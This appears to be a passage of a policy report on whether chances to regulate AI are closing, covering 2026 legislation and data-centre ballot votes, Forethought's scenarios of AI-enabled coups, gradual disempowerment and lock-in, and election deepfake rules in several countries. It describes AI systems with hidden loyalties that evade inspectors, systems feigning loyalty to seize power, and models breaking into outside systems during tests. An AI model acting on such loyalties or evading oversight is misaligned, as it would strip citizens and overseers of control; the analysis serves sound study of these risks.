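If the AI industry's growth were making it harder to regulate, states should have become less willing to legislate and voters less willing to defy the industry. States introduced more bills in 2026, but the bills were narrower. Governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped earlier, broader bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for biased systems, because they considered them too hard on the industry. Legislators then proposed rules on specific subjects, such as chatbots for children. The industry's economic importance may therefore have limited what states attempt, but it has not stopped them from acting.

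Voters were less cautious. On 3 November, they sided against data centres in all but one of 41 local measures across ten states (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026)). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centres and others only those using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, so familiarity with the industry had not convinced these voters that they needed more of it.

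The near-unanimous result exaggerates national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised, and some were only advisory. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and a September CNN poll cited by Rouhandeh found that more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

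*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, so people who vote against a data centre are not necessarily asking for rules on political AI. The bans will not hinder AI persuasion, since a campaign can rent computers in another state. The votes do show that people can still defeat a rich industry when it raises their electricity bills. Covert political influence does not raise those bills, so it may never provoke a comparable revolt.

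Congress gained a different reason to act in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. By mid-September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, although McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. He was right about the timing, since the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

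The elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and many of them campaigned against data centres. The president can still veto their bills, however, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the veto to push Congress towards light regulation, which he welcomes (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Congress can investigate companies without the president's approval. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Subpoenas could reduce Collingridge's information problem by forcing companies to reveal how they train their models and what they know about political uses.

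The window for federal rules on AI developers was probably more open in December 2026 than a year earlier. A veto would not count as closing it, since the 2028 presidential election could still reverse that outcome. The clearest sign that the window was closing would be if Congress continued to reject popular rules after that election because too much of the economy depended on the companies.

A better chance of passing AI legislation does not guarantee a rule against AI-enabled control. Voters are angry about electricity bills, and lawmakers are alarmed by models that break into computers, so a new law is most likely to address those problems. The Senate's duty of care could cover political manipulation if its drafters included that among the harms. If they did not, Congress could pass the first major federal AI law, override the states, and leave no legislature free to regulate how developers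 build models for political ends.

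## How AI could let rulers govern without people's cooperation

A ruler who wants to stay in office whatever voters decide needs help from far more people than a company that wants weak regulation, which has to win over legislators whom voters can still replace. Soldiers have to follow the ruler's orders, officials have to carry out decrees, and workers have to produce the wealth that the state taxes, and any of them can refuse. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

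Even a small risk of refusal is a strong check on a plan that needs many people. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election illegally, the plan needs *N* people, and each has the same independent chance *p* of refusing or warning the public. Then:

chance that everyone goes along = (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 2%, a plan that needs 100 people has a 13% chance of getting past all of them, while a plan that needs only five people and leaves the rest of the work to obedient machines has a 90% chance.

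In practice, people's decisions depend on what they expect others to do. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station or telling a meeting of generals that everyone present has agreed. This explains how a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country, and why coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

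### Loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

The most visible method is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly put one leader's orders first. Leaders have everyday reasons to want this, since obedient staff get more done. A head of state who formally commands the army can also argue that its machines should obey him. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.

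A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies most likely to create one. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would help build its successor, and so on, until a later model that had inherited the loyalty was running military equipment. Inspectors who tested only the military system would be testing it several generations after the loyalty was first built in.

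The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan political strategy, find gaps in constitutional safeguards or break into military systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if the software ran as efficiently as a human brain. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anyone attempting something that large today has to recruit people and convince them the project is at least acceptable.

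A legislature would have more time to deal with some of these dangers than others. It can see singular loyalty in contracts and orders, so it could still object after the government had bought its first systems. A secret loyalty gives no such warning, and inspections would help most before a compromised model began training its successors. Exclusive access depends on how far ahead the leader is. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which limits how exclusive any capability can be, but Forethought argues that once AI speeds up AI research, a lag of months could become an enormous gap.

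### One path to power

For an elected leader, the most natural path uses open loyalty and could begin with decisions that look like ordinary modernisation.

1. The government automates parts of its administration and armed forces to save money, improve services or keep up with a rival power.
2. The leader insists that the systems give priority to his orders. Their instructions also tell them to obey the law, but don't settle what happens when the two conflict.
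3. Officials who object resign or lose their jobs, and AI takes over their work. The leader now needs fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.
4. With cheap labour, the government makes full use of legal powers it never had the staff to exercise. It investigates opponents selectively and watches more people.
5. In a crisis, the leader ignores a court or dissolves the legislature. Machines secure the main public buildings while human soldiers, unsure what their colleagues will do, wait.
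6. Civil servants and workers strike, but AI systems do their jobs, so the strike costs the leader little.

While the government is still buying AI systems to replace officials, a legislature can stop it through its ordinary control over budgets and contracts, without having to predict a coup. Once AI has replaced the officials who would have enforced a new restriction, the legislature depends on people and machines the leader controls. The chance to regulate could therefore pass before anything looks like a coup. Of all the ways AI might prevent its own regulation, this one gives the strongest reason to act early, provided the technology becomes good enough to do those officials' work.

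### How much of the technology exists

Forethought said in April 2025 that its argument depended on AI far more capable than any then available. It assumed systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers.

| Capability | How far it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Out-persuading human experts | Shown in written conversation, although hidden persuasion through an everyday chatbot had little effect |
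| Breaking into computer systems | AI models have entered real outside systems during tests, but taking over many military systems at once would be much harder |
| Hiding a loyalty from skilled inspectors | Researchers have built models that conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought called such deception basic and easy to discover |
| Doing AI research without people | AI agents contribute to research, but the leading companies still employ human researchers |
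| Replacing soldiers | Armies use drones and other partly autonomous weapons, but still depend on soldiers |

The capabilities that need only software are the furthest advanced, and a leader can do a great deal of damage without robot soldiers. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Its government brought this about mainly by filling courts and other institutions with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson calls this an executive coup and thinks it is a more realistic danger in established democracies than a military coup, even without AI. The lack of robot armies therefore protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against a gradual one.

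### Would anyone stop it?

Almost everyone would lose from such a takeover, including most people who are powerful today. Generals, judges, rival executives and opposition parties all have reasons to check a leader who is gaining too much power. Forethought also expects powerful people to support safeguards while none of them knows who will be able to seize control.

That support could disappear once one faction knows it is winning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list this loss of uncertainty as one reason some opportunities close early. 80,000 Hours adds that people who believe their rivals are about to seize power may try to seize it first. Elites' self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect that an early agreement is possible, but it is not a reliable restraint on them later.

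Armed forces also tend to be cautious. Officers know that a sound command structure matters, and they have little reason to hand their jobs to machines controlled by a politician. Forethought accepts that militaries will be careful, but expects a war or an arms race to make them less so. It also argues that a coup would not need a fully automated army. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the forces could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

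The 10% figure is less convincing for machines than for people. In Singh's account, a battalion that joins a coup is frightening partly because it suggests that other officers support the plot. If the battalion were made up of robots, its participation would suggest only that someone had programmed them to take part. Human soldiers who knew this might be more willing to resist, unless the robots could defeat them outright or most of the other 90% were also machines.

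Several companies make advanced AI, but this may not prevent a monopoly. Forethought expects the number to shrink as costs rise and as AI accelerates the leader's research. A government might also merge the companies' work into one national project. Even if competition survives, it does not prevent power from concentrating inside each company, and it does not help much against a president who can buy loyal systems from whichever supplier agrees to build them. It protects better against a plot by one company, because rivals could use their models to look for signs of sabotage.

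AI models might also refuse to take part. Developers already train them to reject harmful requests, and could train military systems to reject illegal orders. Forethought recommends this but gives several reasons it could fail. Employees at AI companies already use versions with few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand one too. In a constitutional crisis, officials may disagree about what is legal, and many steps towards an executive coup are lawful taken separately.

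A hundred soldiers offer close to a hundred separate chances that someone will refuse an order, but a hundred copies of one AI model are likely to respond in much the same way. If their training makes them refuse, they may resist a leader more reliably than any army, since they can't be bribed or frighten​ed one at a time. Without such training, there may be nobody left to object. Control over how the models are trained would matter as much as control over the appointment of generals does now.

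Fear of the AI could deter some plotters. A leader who doubts that a system will do what he wants has reason not to put it in control of an army. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons power might remain distributed. This fear would deter fewer plotters as developers got better at making AI do what they want, which is also a central aim of safety research.

### Elections that continue but decide little

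A ruling group may not need to cancel elections. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a future United States in which people still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems biased towards the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much the state will hand out. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what the public believes. Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

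Her story depends on AI shaping opinion much more effectively than it has so far. As long as officials count the votes honestly, a majority could elect someone who promised to take power away from the companies. To prevent that, the companies would have to control which candidates ran or what voters wanted. The stealth persuasion experiment and the poor results of AI-funded candidates in 2026 suggest that neither is easy. Hadshar also raises the hopeful possibility that AI tools could help large numbers of people coordinate and make the majority more powerful than before.

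Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need their cooperation, which citizens can withhold even between elections. A government that depends on skilled workers has to educate them, and one that needs willing soldiers and taxpayers has to keep some of their goodwill. Dictators face this pressure too. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this a substantial reason why both later became democracies.

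AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens' cooperation in several ways at once. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would have less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. Automated police and soldiers would give rulers less reason to fear unrest. Politicians might also rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, which would make both the laws and the interpretations harder for citizens to challenge. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, if governments adopted each system because it was cheaper or because a rival country had one.

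The best real-world comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments can often ignore citizens because they don't need to tax them. Luke Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) applies this "resource curse" to AI, and Forethought makes the same comparison. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a large new source of revenue if they are strong before it arrives. Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs them for none of these things.

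There is little sign that citizens have lost this leverage yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments are also far from relying on AI for revenue. Texas gives up billions of dollars in sales tax to attract data centres, which is almost the opposite of what a rentier state does. A sustained fall in labour's share, together with a rise in the share of tax revenue that comes from AI companies, would be a better warning that citizens are losing leverage than anything visible on election day.

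### Why such a regime might last

Past dictatorships have been vulnerable to foreign enemies, unreliable subordinates and the deaths of their rulers. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with rivals that had different systems of government. A regime with AI enforcers could remove some of these weaknesses. Its soldiers would not change sides, and strikes would not stop its factories. The ruler would still die, but machines could keep enforcing his wishes after his death.

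Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed this into a general argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The aims of human institutions change over time because each generation reinterprets them. An AI system could keep an exact record of the original aims, store copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. The paper concludes that an institution run this way could pursue its goals for millions of years if it could defeat every outside threat.

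That condition is very demanding, because it requires control of nearly the whole world. There is also no historical example to test the argument against. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in in his essays on the importance of this century, but later listed it among their weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel rather than a detailed study. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but the evidence is still theoretical.

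Several things could end a regime like this while it controlled only one country. A foreign rival could defeat it or outgrow it. Hadshar worries that powerful states might one day end their rivalry by using AI to enforce permanent agreements, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible. Members of the ruling group could also turn on one another. The regime would need electricity, data centres and advanced chips. Only a small number of factories make those chips, so foreign suppliers could put pressure on the regime until it could make everything itself. AI systems that had only pretended to be loyal could overthrow the ruler, but that would not return power to the citizens.

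The claim about millions of years hardly matters for the timing of regulation. If citizens could not remove a government for thirty years, most of the adults living under it would lose their chance to regulate AI.

### Putting a date on the closing

One simulation posted online estimates that the chance to prevent permanent concentration of power will end in about 2027. In the simulation, AI companies gain power as their models improve and replace workers. After about a year and a half, rising unemployment makes the public aware of the problem, and roughly two and a half years later the legislature acts. Lobbying then weakens the law:

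effective restraint = strength of the law × (1 − share of it that lobbying cancels)

In the simulation, a crisis begins when AI companies hold 60% of power. This happens in about 2031 if AI replaces workers very quickly. Subtracting the four years of delay gives 2027, the same deadline as in the simulation. Under estimates of slower job losses, the crisis comes in 2038 or 2041.

| How fast AI replaces workers | Crisis | Crisis minus four years |
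|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 2031 | 2027 |
| Slower | 2038 | 2034 |
| Slowest | 2041 | 2037 |

The deadline therefore moves by ten years depending on an input that nobody knows. 80,000 Hours cites a survey that shows how uncertain this input is. Leading AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all human occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116.

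The simulation's bleakest result, that less than 8% of any legal restraint survives until the crisis, depends on its assumption about lobbying. Even a perfect law would keep only 5% of its effect if lobbying could cancel 95% of it, but would keep half if lobbying could cancel only half. The simulation assumes that lobbying's influence grows with its budgets, but the two did not rise together in 2026, when states introduced more AI bills and voters opposed data centres despite the industry's election spending. The simulation's dates, its creator admits, could also be wrong by three to five years, which is more than the time left before 2027.

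Jedlička's (2026) sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives reasons to doubt that better data would produce a reliable date. Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. People interpret events, form movements and fight back, so the future can branch or change direction suddenly. Predictions can also alter what they predict, as when a rumour that a bank will fail starts the withdrawals that ruin it. If enough people believed that the window would close in 2027, legislators might act sooner to protect democracy, or ambitious leaders might act sooner to seize power.

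The data-centre votes fit Jedlička's view well. But resistance works best while governments still need the people who resist. Machines that replaced soldiers and workers would remove much of the feedback he describes, so events could become easier to predict after a takeover than before it. His argument is also no reason to think there is plenty of time, because if the future is not fixed, the chance to prevent a takeover may end early as easily as late.

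MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. A legislature can plan for this without knowing when it will happen by tying a rule to an event it can observe rather than a date, such as the army's first order for weapons that need no soldiers to operate them.

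## When governments regulated AI in elections: before or after its use

Elections offer the longest record of governments trying to regulate a political use of AI in time. Texas and California banned election deepfakes in 2019, more than three years before the first well-documented one aimed at an American candidate. Most other governments acted after the first use, typically a year and a half to two years later. Acting first has made less difference than the closing-window argument implies. Neither 2019 law is known to have led to a penalty. South Korea and Brazil both acted late, but South Korea has enforced its rules thousands of times and Brazil hundreds of times.

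### The dates

The regulatory lag depends on where one looks for the first political use. In May 2018 a Belgian party, sp.a, published a fake video of Donald Trump telling Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The first well-documented American case came in February 2023, when an account posing as a Chicago news outlet posted a clip with the cloned voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor. The Texas law came 15 months after the Belgian video but 42 months before the Chicago clip. The table uses the first known use within the country or union that made the rule, because that is the harm its legislators could have prevented.

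| Rule | Capability public | First political use there | Adopted | In force | First known enforcement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: ban on deepfake videos | Late 2017 | February 2023 (US) | June 2019 | September 2019 | None | −42 |
| California: first ban on deceptive media | Late 2017 | February 2023 (US) | October 2019 | January 2020 | None | −38 |
| South Korea: 90-day ban, labels at other times | Late 2017 | January 2022 | December 2023 | January 2024 | Fines, December 2025 | 24 |
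| US communications regulator: cloned voices in robocalls | Early 2023 | January 2024 | February 2024 | February 2024 | August 2024, under other rules | 0.6 |
| Brazil: deepfake ban and labels | Late 2017 | August 2022 | February 2024 | March 2024 | 2024 campaign | 19 |
| California: wider ban | Late 2017 | February 2023 (US) | September 2024 | September 2024 | None; blocked October 2024 | 19 |
| US election commission: fakes of candidates | Late 2017 | June 2023 | No new rule | | | 42 and rising |
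| EU: ban on manipulative systems | November 2022 | No clear case | May 2024 | February 2025 | None | |
| EU: "harmful manipulation" in the code for large models | November 2022 | No clear case | July 2025 | August 2025, voluntary | None | |
| EU: labels on deepfakes | Late 2017 | May 2018 | May 2024 | August 2026 | None | 98 |
| Brazil: chatbots may not recommend candidates | November 2022 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | None | About 0 |

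The date of regulation can vary greatly depending on whether one counts from a law's adoption, its entry into force or its enforcement. South Korea's legislature adopted its ban 23 months after the first use, and the ban took effect a month later, but the first fines came after 47 months. California's 2024 law took effect the day the governor signed it, and a judge blocked most of it 15 days later. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its ban on manipulation applied only from February 2025, and fines became possible in August 2025. A campaign that worries about its reputation may change its behaviour as soon as a law passes, but an anonymous forger has no reason to do so until someone enforces it.

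Governments that were late could still act. None of the late entries in the table meets the test for a closed window. The US election commission's entry doesn't meet it because AI did not cause the failure there. But the table can't show how often windows close. It contains eleven entries from six jurisdictions, picked because they are well known, and all but one are adopted rules. All six jurisdictions hold competitive elections, so a government that had used AI to entrench itself would not be among them. The dates of first use also record only the first use that anyone noticed. A private conversation with a biased chatbot, unlike a fake video, may leave no public trace, so rules on such conversations will tend to look earlier relative to first use than they were. An average would mean little because there are so few cases and a different choice of starting date can change Texas from late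 to early.

### What the 2019 laws had to guess

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Offenders faced up to one year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000, according to Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019). California's law covered audio as well as video, applied for 60 days before an election and let the candidate sue. It exempted satire and anything labelled as manipulated.

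Legislators in both states correctly expected fakes but had to guess what form they would take, an example of Collingridge's information problem. The Texas law covers only a "video", so it would not have applied to a robocall in a cloned voice. It also requires proof that the maker intended to deceive. When Ken Paxton's 2026 Senate campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the campaign meant to deceive viewers rather than mock him, and that the video ran within 30 days of the election.

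The lack of known prosecutions does not prove that the laws failed. They may have deterred someone, and there was little to prosecute in their first three years. But Route Fifty warned in 2019 that enforcement could be difficult, and neither state assigned enforcement to an agency that would actively look for violations.

South Korean legislators referred to the 60-day period in California's early law when they designed their own ban, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). An early rule can save later legislators some of the work of deciding what to forbid, even if it is rarely used at home. California's law also had an expiry date, which legislators later moved from 2023 to 2027. The expiry date forced them to look at the law again, which is close to what Collingridge advised.

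### South Korea moves from novelty to ban

In South Korea's presidential campaign of early 2022, Yoon Suk Yeol's party used an openly artificial deepfake of him to answer voters' questions, and the videos were popular with people in their 20s and 30s. By June, when Yoon was president, some of the party's local candidates were using a deepfake of him to make it look as if he had endorsed them. The National Election Commission could do little, because election law at the time had no penalty for this.

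A committee of South Korea's National Assembly took up the subject in November 2023. It first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, and members discussed how AI could make campaigning cheaper. Then committee member Jang Dong-hyeok argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. His colleagues settled on a complete ban for the 90 days before a vote, with labels required at other times. The Assembly passed the bill on 20 December, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*). Legislators spent less than two of the 24 months of lag on the bill, and for most of the rest they had not yet taken it up.

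Enforcement has been extensive but mild. During the 2025 presidential election the commission recorded 10,510 cases. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, it had asked for the deletion of 8,832 posts, with hundreds more each day. It had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation, so about one post in 250 led to anything beyond deletion. The first fines, of 5 million won ($3,400) each, went to two people who had not labelled their material (MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025)). The first complaint to the police followed in February 2026, against Park Seong-jin, a would-be candidate for district mayor in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report in which *Time* magazine chose him to lead the district, and he withdrew two weeks after the complaint.

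The commission has a 440-member team that handles false information and a detection program called Aegis, but thousands of people saw an AI-generated picture of a man resembling the candidate Cho Kuk, shopping in a party jacket, before anyone established that it was fake. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they have trouble finding content in private group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. They also get complaints from supporters who made a video out of enthusiasm and ask why the state is interfering. Because the ban is a blanket one, legislators did not have to define which fakes are harmful, and officials have to delete many harmless ones.

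### Brazil's electoral court makes its own rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), unlike electoral bodies in most countries, both judges election disputes and writes the detailed rules for each election, so it does not have to wait for Congress to legislate. After faked clips of television news presenters circulated in the 2022 campaign, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) required campaigns to label AI-generated content and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. Platforms share liability if they do not immediately remove unlabelled AI content.

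Under Brazilian law, the rules that Brazil's electoral court makes apply to the coming election only if it publishes them by 5 March of that year. The 2024 rules appeared in the official gazette on 4 March. If they had appeared a day or two later, they would have missed that October's municipal elections and applied only from the next ones. The same law forbids the court to restrict rights or create new penalties, so it could threaten candidates with removal only by classing deepfakes as an abuse of power, which already carried that penalty.

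Brazil's electoral court tightened its AI rules in March 2026, ahead of October's general election. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may post new AI content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label (TSE (2026)). Such a ban would have covered the audio clip that spread in Slovakia two days before its 2023 election. Judges may also require whoever published a disputed recording to prove that it is genuine. This helps candidates who have been faked, but a politician could also falsely call a real recording a deepfake and leave the journalist who published it with the burden of proof in the last week of a campaign.

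The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* (2026) reports complaints from Brazilian election lawyers. Fernando Neisser, who teaches electoral law in São Paulo, asked how Instagram could be expected to spot fakes that the courts and even the federal police struggle to identify. The rules place almost no duties on the companies whose models make the fakes. They are also unclear about WhatsApp and Telegram, which carry most of Brazil's political content.

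Brazilian electoral courts have used the rules often, issuing 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026 (Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026)). Compliance was still poor. Fact-checkers examined 920 pieces of AI content from the 2026 campaign and classed 554 as deepfakes, and most of the posts lacked the required label, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). The fact-checkers chose which posts to examine, so the figures don't show how common unlabelled fakes were among all campaign material.

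On 1 September, a month before the vote, Brazil's electoral court narrowed its own ban on deepfakes. Jair Bolsonaro's party had shown an AI-generated video at its convention in which the former president endorsed his son Flávio for president, and rival parties had asked the court to act. The judges refused by four votes to three, holding that content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording. By five votes to two, they added that the ban covers only election propaganda (Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026)). The 2024 text of the ban had no explicit test of realism. There are good reasons for one, since without it a candidate could lose their seat over a cartoon. But the court adopted it by a single vote in the middle of a campaign, which suggests that an early rule settles little until courts have applied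 it to real cases.

### Washington after the New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, ruled unanimously that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law. That law already barred most robocalls with such voices unless the recipient had consented.

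This is the shortest lag in the table among cases with a clear first use, because the FCC did not need a new law. Congress had written the 1991 law broadly enough to cover technology that did not yet exist. Punishing those responsible took longer and relied on other rules. A telephone company that carried the calls agreed in August to pay $1 million, and in September the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million. Both cases concerned false caller-ID information, which would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

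*AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) describes how the other federal responses achieved little. In July 2024 the FCC proposed that television and radio advertisements disclose their use of AI. The FCC has no power over streaming, social media or other online advertisements, and the rule could not have taken effect before early voting. A Republican commissioner called the plan a Democratic manoeuvre and said the matter belonged to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

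The FEC had been considering a petition to ban deceptive AI fakes of candidates. In August it said it would not write a rule because it lacked the legal authority and technical expertise. In September it compromised, saying it would enforce its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation whatever technology the offender used. That ban is narrow because it mainly targets people who falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party. At least one FEC commissioner also cited the bills pending in Congress as a reason to wait. Congress did not pass them, so each body had a reason to leave the problem to another.

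The FEC did not act despite public support and ample warning. In a 2023 poll cited by Sanders and Schneier, more than half of Americans wanted the federal government to outlaw all AI-generated content in political advertisements. The DeSantis campaign had published its fake pictures of Trump more than a year earlier. The FEC's inaction is evidence that an agency can be too late for an election even with plenty of notice, for reasons unrelated to AI. Any law protecting elections from AI would have to get through the same deadlocked institutions.

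### Why American courts strike down deepfake laws

Nineteen US states had passed laws on election deepfakes by September 2024, according to Sanders and Schneier, which filled part of the gap. Unlike the laws in South Korea and Brazil, these are subject to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects even false political speech in most circumstances.

Legal challenges to election deepfake laws usually argue that the laws are "content-based", meaning that they apply to speech because of what it says. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional unless it passes strict scrutiny, which requires the state to pursue a compelling interest in the least restrictive way available. Judges readily accept that honest elections are a compelling interest, but states tend to fail the second requirement. A deepfake law may also cover parody, or false statements that cause no specific harm,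 and the state could often have used a milder remedy, such as publishing a correction.

The Texas Senate Research Center's analysis of the state's 2019 deepfake bill conceded that the technology "likely cannot be constitutionally banned altogether", so the bill limited the offence to elections. That may not be narrow enough. The same section of the election code contained an older offence, which made it a crime to disguise the source of a campaign message. Prosecutors used it against John Stafford, a Democratic activist who had sent text messages that seemed to come from conservative campaigns. A Texas appeals court struck down the older offence in 2023 because it could also reach anonymous speech and satire (National Law Review (2024)). The state's highest criminal court agreed that it burdened "core political speech", as the free-speech group FIRE reports. The ruling left the deepfake offence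 in force, but that offence also depends on an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. A first prosecution would probably test whether it is constitutional.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris ridiculed her. Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such things should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed several bills, including AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote, and sometimes for 60 days after it, if the distributor acted with malice (Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*). Kohls sued the same day to challenge the new laws.

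Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but found that the law reached far beyond the falsehoods that states may punish, such as defamation, because it covered content merely likely to hurt a candidate's electoral prospects. It also allowed parody only with a label so large that it would have filled the screen on some videos. He thought candidates could answer most fakes with more speech. In August 2025 he struck down the whole law. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, ruling that a 1996 federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

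The weakest part of the judge's reasoning is his reliance on people being able to answer false content with more speech. Harris's campaign had months to reply to a video that circulated in July, but this remedy works much less well for recordings released just before the vote, such as the Slovak clip and the New Hampshire robocall. A ban limited to the last few days before an election would fit his reasoning much better than one lasting 120 days.

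Some narrower laws have a better chance of surviving in court. The US Supreme Court has indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) recommends banning deepfakes likely to suppress votes, such as a fake scene of a closed polling station, in the last 60 days before an election, and requiring plain disclosure for most other manipulated media. Disclosure rules restrict less speech than bans do, although California lost partly because of the size of the labels it required. Minnesota made election deepfakes a crime in 2023. In January 2025, a judge refused Kohls's request to suspend that law because she found that it did not put his labelled parodies at risk, so the case left the main constitutional question open.

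These rulings matter to the closing-window argument because they show that a legislature can act in time and still end up without a rule. California's second ban took effect before a presidential election but was in force for only two weeks. The state would have gained more from a modest law that survived in court.

### Europe's rules on manipulation

American, Korean and Brazilian legislators mostly wrote rules about fake media. Experiments suggest that a long conversation with an AI can change opinions much more than a typical advertisement does, without impersonating anyone. The EU is the main jurisdiction with rules that might apply to such conversations.

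Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

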